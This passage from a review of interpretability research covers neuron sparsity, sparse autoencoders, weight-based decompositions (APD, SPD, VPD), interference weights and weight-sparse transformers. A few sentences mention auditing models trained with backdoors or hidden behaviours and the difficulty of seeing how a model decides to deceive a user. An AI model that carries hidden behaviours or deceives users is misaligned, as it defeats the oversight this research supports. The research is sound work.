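A description also has to be sparse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. The team used this sparsity to trace circuits of neurons without training a second model. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

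That is few enough for a person to read, but subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, often a choice between two forms such as "is" and "are". The result doesn't show that a small circuit of neurons could explain something as complicated as a refusal or the plan behind a long answer.

The number is much larger for everything a model does on a token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number a reader would have to consider went up:

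| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token. SAEs often use between 20 and 160 latents, but they have much larger errors when they cover every layer. Neither neurons nor SAEs therefore give a short and accurate account of a whole forward pass.

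inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each token passes through a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left its neurons untouched. With those neurons included, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings the number needed down to 12%, which is still sparse but less so than the headline.

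The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only computer code, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert it goes to.

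Independent checks like these are valuable because Cammarata and Tigges both work for Goodfire, which has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Unusual inputs and combinations of neurons

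Safety researchers often care most about inputs that don't appear in ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents the Goodfire results come from. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, the rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a minimum standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

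Two results partly answer this. The texts written to activate neurons produced stronger responses than anything in the 10-billion-token collection, so the descriptions hold somewhat beyond ordinary data. Shone and Dunlap also studied models that researchers had trained to have backdoors or other hidden behaviours, and neurons helped an auditor find those behaviours. But a text written to activate one neuron is the easiest kind of unusual input to predict. A jailbreak might involve thousands of neurons in combinations that are rare in normal text, even if each neuron fires for a familiar reason.

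Several well-known researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay when it appeared. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the public would come away with an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

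Experiments by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, which came out a few weeks later, somewhat weakened Potts's complaint but not Hilton's. Someone can know what every neuron responds to and still not know how a model proves a theorem or decides to deceive a user, just as someone can know every word in a contract without understanding the deal. Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

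Other evidence suggests that combinations of neurons matter a good deal. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of a line of text as a position on a curve in the residual stream, and an analyst who listed the neurons that write to the curve would still have to work out its shape. Attention layers have no such neurons, yet they determine which earlier words a model uses. Even Goodfire does not expect neurons to be enough. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicted in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers would read the MLP layers fairly directly, use dictionaries of small subspaces for the residual stream, and break attention layers down by their weights.

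## Describing the weights instead of the activations

Neurons and SAE latents both divide up activations, and an analyst can study either without looking at what the next layer does with those activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that this approach is likely to produce the wrong units.

### What activations can't show

The first of their two premises is that activations contain patterns the network doesn't use. An activation is a transformed version of an input, so it inherits patterns from the data, and a network of limited size can't use them all. Suppose a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats them as unrelated numbers. The curve will still appear in the activations, and an analyst may think the network uses it.

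The second premise is that some of the structure a network does use is invisible in any single layer. Chughtai and Bushnaq give the example of a network that approximates x² with ten neurons. Three are enough to show the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

output = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃.

When x is 1, 2 or 3, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and the outputs are 1, 4 and 9. The next layer uses only the sum h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃, so (2, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 0) give the same output. An SAE has to reconstruct all three activations, and nothing in them shows that the next layer uses only this sum. Looking at each neuron separately doesn't help either, because none of them computes x².

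Here, the output weights give the answer immediately. But Chughtai and Bushnaq also imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. These groups overlap, and the important directions are much harder to find.

One reply is that some methods already use information from later in the network. Transcoders use a layer's output as well as its input, and end-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's final predictions. Chughtai and Bushnaq see these methods as a step in the right direction and a concession that one layer's activations aren't enough, but they doubt that current versions solve the problem. If a layer only rotated the curve of inputs, a transcoder could still divide the curve into pieces, even though the network never uses the curve's shape. A transcoder can also take shortcuts, as Olah's memorising latent did.

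Another reply is that researchers can change a unit and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This can expose a unit that does nothing, but changing a direction that is only close to the right one may also change behaviour. And someone who wants to know which concepts a model represents may not mind if an SAE finds "red square" where the model uses "red" and "square" separately. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt activation-based methods, but it doesn't prove that they fail. Chughtai and Bushnaq acknowledge this, and point out that their title says "may be doomed".

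### Splitting the weights into parts

The weights contain the network's whole computation, so one remedy is to decompose them directly. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It treats all the network's weights as one long list θ and writes it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

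Each component has as many entries as θ, so it can combine small parts of many neurons and layers. For example, if a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, one component could contain all of those weights.

There are infinitely many ways to write θ as a sum, so APD uses three losses to choose between them:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
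- For the minimality loss, APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It runs the network with only the k largest contributors and measures how far the output moves from the original.
- The simplicity loss penalises active components that have a high rank or span many layers. A rank-one matrix reads along one direction and writes along another, and a matrix's rank is the number of such pairs needed to build it. Like L0, rank changes in jumps, so the loss adds up the strengths of the pairs instead, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1.

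The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows why all three losses are useful. Its directions are the columns of the matrix

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | √3/2 | −√3/2 |

Call this matrix W. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx), which writes the features into two coordinates and then reads them back by projection. Here are three ways to split W, all of which add up to it exactly:

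| Components | Number needed when one feature is active | Rank of each |
|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix | 1 | 2 |
| The two rows | 1 for feature 1, 2 for feature 2 or 3 | 1 |
| The three columns | 1 | 1 |

When feature 2 is active, the correct output is (0, 1, 0). The first row alone gives (0, 0.25, 0.25) and the second row alone gives (0, 0.75, 0), so the network needs both. The second column alone gives the right answer. Splitting by columns therefore works best and gives one simple component per feature.

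Braun and colleagues tested APD on a trained network of this kind, with five features in two dimensions. The components it found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but they were about 11% too short. APD's training was also brittle, and it worked here only after an adjustment that didn't help in other cases.

A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Each neuron helps compute several functions, so a list of neurons can't separate the functions. APD found a component for each function, although some components also contained part of a second one. This is a clear advantage over neurons if real networks compute in the same way, which Cammarata disputes.

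### Testing what the network can do without

APD is impractical for large models because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The analyst also has to guess k, and the estimates of each component's contribution can be poor. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a method that deals with all three problems.

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents. For a 3,072-by-768 matrix, describing each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can still handle superposition.

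SPD learns to predict a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for each subcomponent on each input, instead of keeping a fixed number of parts. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. A subcomponent with a g of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with a g of 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on, and the network's output should stay the same. Training penalises both high values of g and changes in the output, so g should be high only where the network needs the subcomponent.

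The random amounts matter because two parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so someone who tried only that would conclude that the network uses neither. Random ablation will soon weaken one more than the other, and the output will change.

SPD found the right mechanisms in all of APD's toy models and in two harder ones, without shrinking them. However, it splits a mechanism that spans several layers into pieces, which the analyst has to group. The right groups were obvious in the toy models but wouldn't be in a language model.

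### A whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) extended the approach to a complete but small language model. Its method, VPD, adds adversarial ablations. It searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose partial removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand that removal.

This helps rule out a decomposition with a separate, made-up component for every training text, the equivalent of an SAE with one latent per data point. Such a decomposition could look perfectly sparse and accurate, but it would fail when the other components were partly on. VPD also penalises subcomponents that the network needs too often, to keep any one subcomponent from combining unrelated jobs.

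The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD split 24 of its weight matrices, all except those that convert tokens to and from vectors, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

The model's loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important subcomponents on, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after about 8% of its training and 2.94 after about 12%. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE was similar, at 10%, even though the SAE covered only one layer and VPD covers every layer. The two models are so different in size that this comparison is very rough.

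VPD preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained with the same objective, although VPD was more robust when test conditions differed from training. After Braun and colleagues excluded VPD subcomponents with very low importance, the rest did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents on an intruder test.

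VPD may also reduce the problem of choosing a dictionary size. When the number of available subcomponents varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders used more latents when they had larger dictionaries. The stable count is encouraging, but it doesn't show that runs with different seeds find the same subcomponents.

Another advantage is that VPD works on attention layers as well as MLPs. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, and takes more information from the tokens whose keys match better. VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent that together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while ablating others had little effect.

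Both of these subcomponents are active on more than 96% of tokens. A comment on the forum post *Interpreting language model parameters* acknowledges that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if they were all active on every token. The method depends on different parts of the network being needed for different tokens.

### Six parts or 150

One example from Braun and colleagues shows how far VPD is from a readable explanation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction, and found that just six were enough with everything else switched off.

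The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they leave out much of the computation that normally determines the prediction. Some carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and others respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to about 90%, which is suspicious because the original model gives it a lower probability. When an adversary could switch some of the other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.05%.

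A search that accounted for adversarial ablations kept 150 subcomponents. Under these ablations, the larger set still gave "her" a probability of 44%, so it was much more faithful, though still incomplete. Braun and colleagues didn't try to explain all 150. Even one of the most important subcomponents was hard to label, because it responded to words about women and in a range of other contexts, many of them scientific.

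Longer attacks expose more serious gaps in the decomposition. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary parts, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so some of these combinations are essential. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every attack, since an adversary can exploit random interference in weights the model isn't really using, but they have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough.

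They also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a favourable case. The edit is still evidence that the subcomponent does what its label describes.

In their announcement, read aloud on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". This is a prediction, because the model they decomposed is dozens of times smaller than Gemma 2 2B. For now, VPD's main achievement is a stricter test of whether an explanation matches the network's mechanism, though VPD's own results often fail the harder versions of that test.

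### Interference weights

The weights between units could mislead an analyst even if the units were perfect. Most units in a transformer communicate through the residual stream, so the network doesn't store a separate weight for each pair. The analyst instead calculates a "virtual weight" by projecting the direction that the first unit writes onto the direction that the second unit reads.

In the triangle, the virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW:

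| From / to | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses the same calculation. The network needs only the 1s, which copy each feature to its output. The −0.5s exist because three directions share two dimensions. Someone who read the table literally would conclude that the features suppress one another for a reason. Such useless or harmful side effects of limited space are called interference weights.

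*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from August 2026, measures interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this weight, but whenever it affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

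The Anthropic researchers scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions, and helpfulness measures how much the loss rises when they remove it. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "E" second. Large weights aren't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights led to parts of Chinese characters, which makes sense.

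To describe the whole model, the researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. They then removed the least effective ones:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
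| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Most of the weights are nearly irrelevant, but the rest are still far too many to read. Keeping only 1% of them, roughly as many as the original model has, badly hurt performance. In a random sample, 48% of weights were helpful on average, but about 2.4% provided 90% of the total benefit. That share would still come to 8 million weights, almost three times as many as the original model has.

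The researchers conclude that better ways to filter weights probably won't be enough, and that they need better units. Their transcoder still contained some polysemantic features, and individual tokens may be the wrong units for a computation that works with languages or parts of speech. Parameter decomposition also has interference weights, because its subcomponents communicate through the residual stream too.

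### Training networks to be readable

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

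They trained the models on Python code and studied 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, holding everything outside the circuit at its average value. On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

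A person can follow every step of the circuit for closing quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

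A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did start leaving out the second bracket as lists got longer. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment made it close a flat list with two. This is better evidence than a good score on ordinary inputs, because the explanation predicted failures that nobody had seen.

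Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable if its total size stays fixed. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most advanced ones.

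Circuits for more complicated behaviour are also harder to understand. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and some smaller parts add another 1,217. Some nodes in the more complex circuits still take part in several tasks.

The small circuits may not be faithful either. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and also found that their circuits were usually smaller than those of ordinary models. Drori then used the same kind of search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "she"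 and "he", had about 10 nodes. The search can apparently create a circuit by choosing what to remove, as well as find an existing one.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did this and failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model was right 81% of the time. Searches that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data produced circuits that behaved very differently on these sentences, so people studying the same sparse model may explain it differently.

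Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit passed a stronger test by correctly predicting the full model's mistakes. Neuronpedia describes a follow-up project that avoids the search, Weightpedia, in which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim pick random nonzero weights from OpenAI's sparse model and try to work out what each one does.

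None of this directly explains the models people use, which have dense weights. Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models by training one of each together, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. The bridges are a kind of sparse autoencoder, so any errors in their translation can make the sparse model's readable circuits a less accurate explanation of the dense model.
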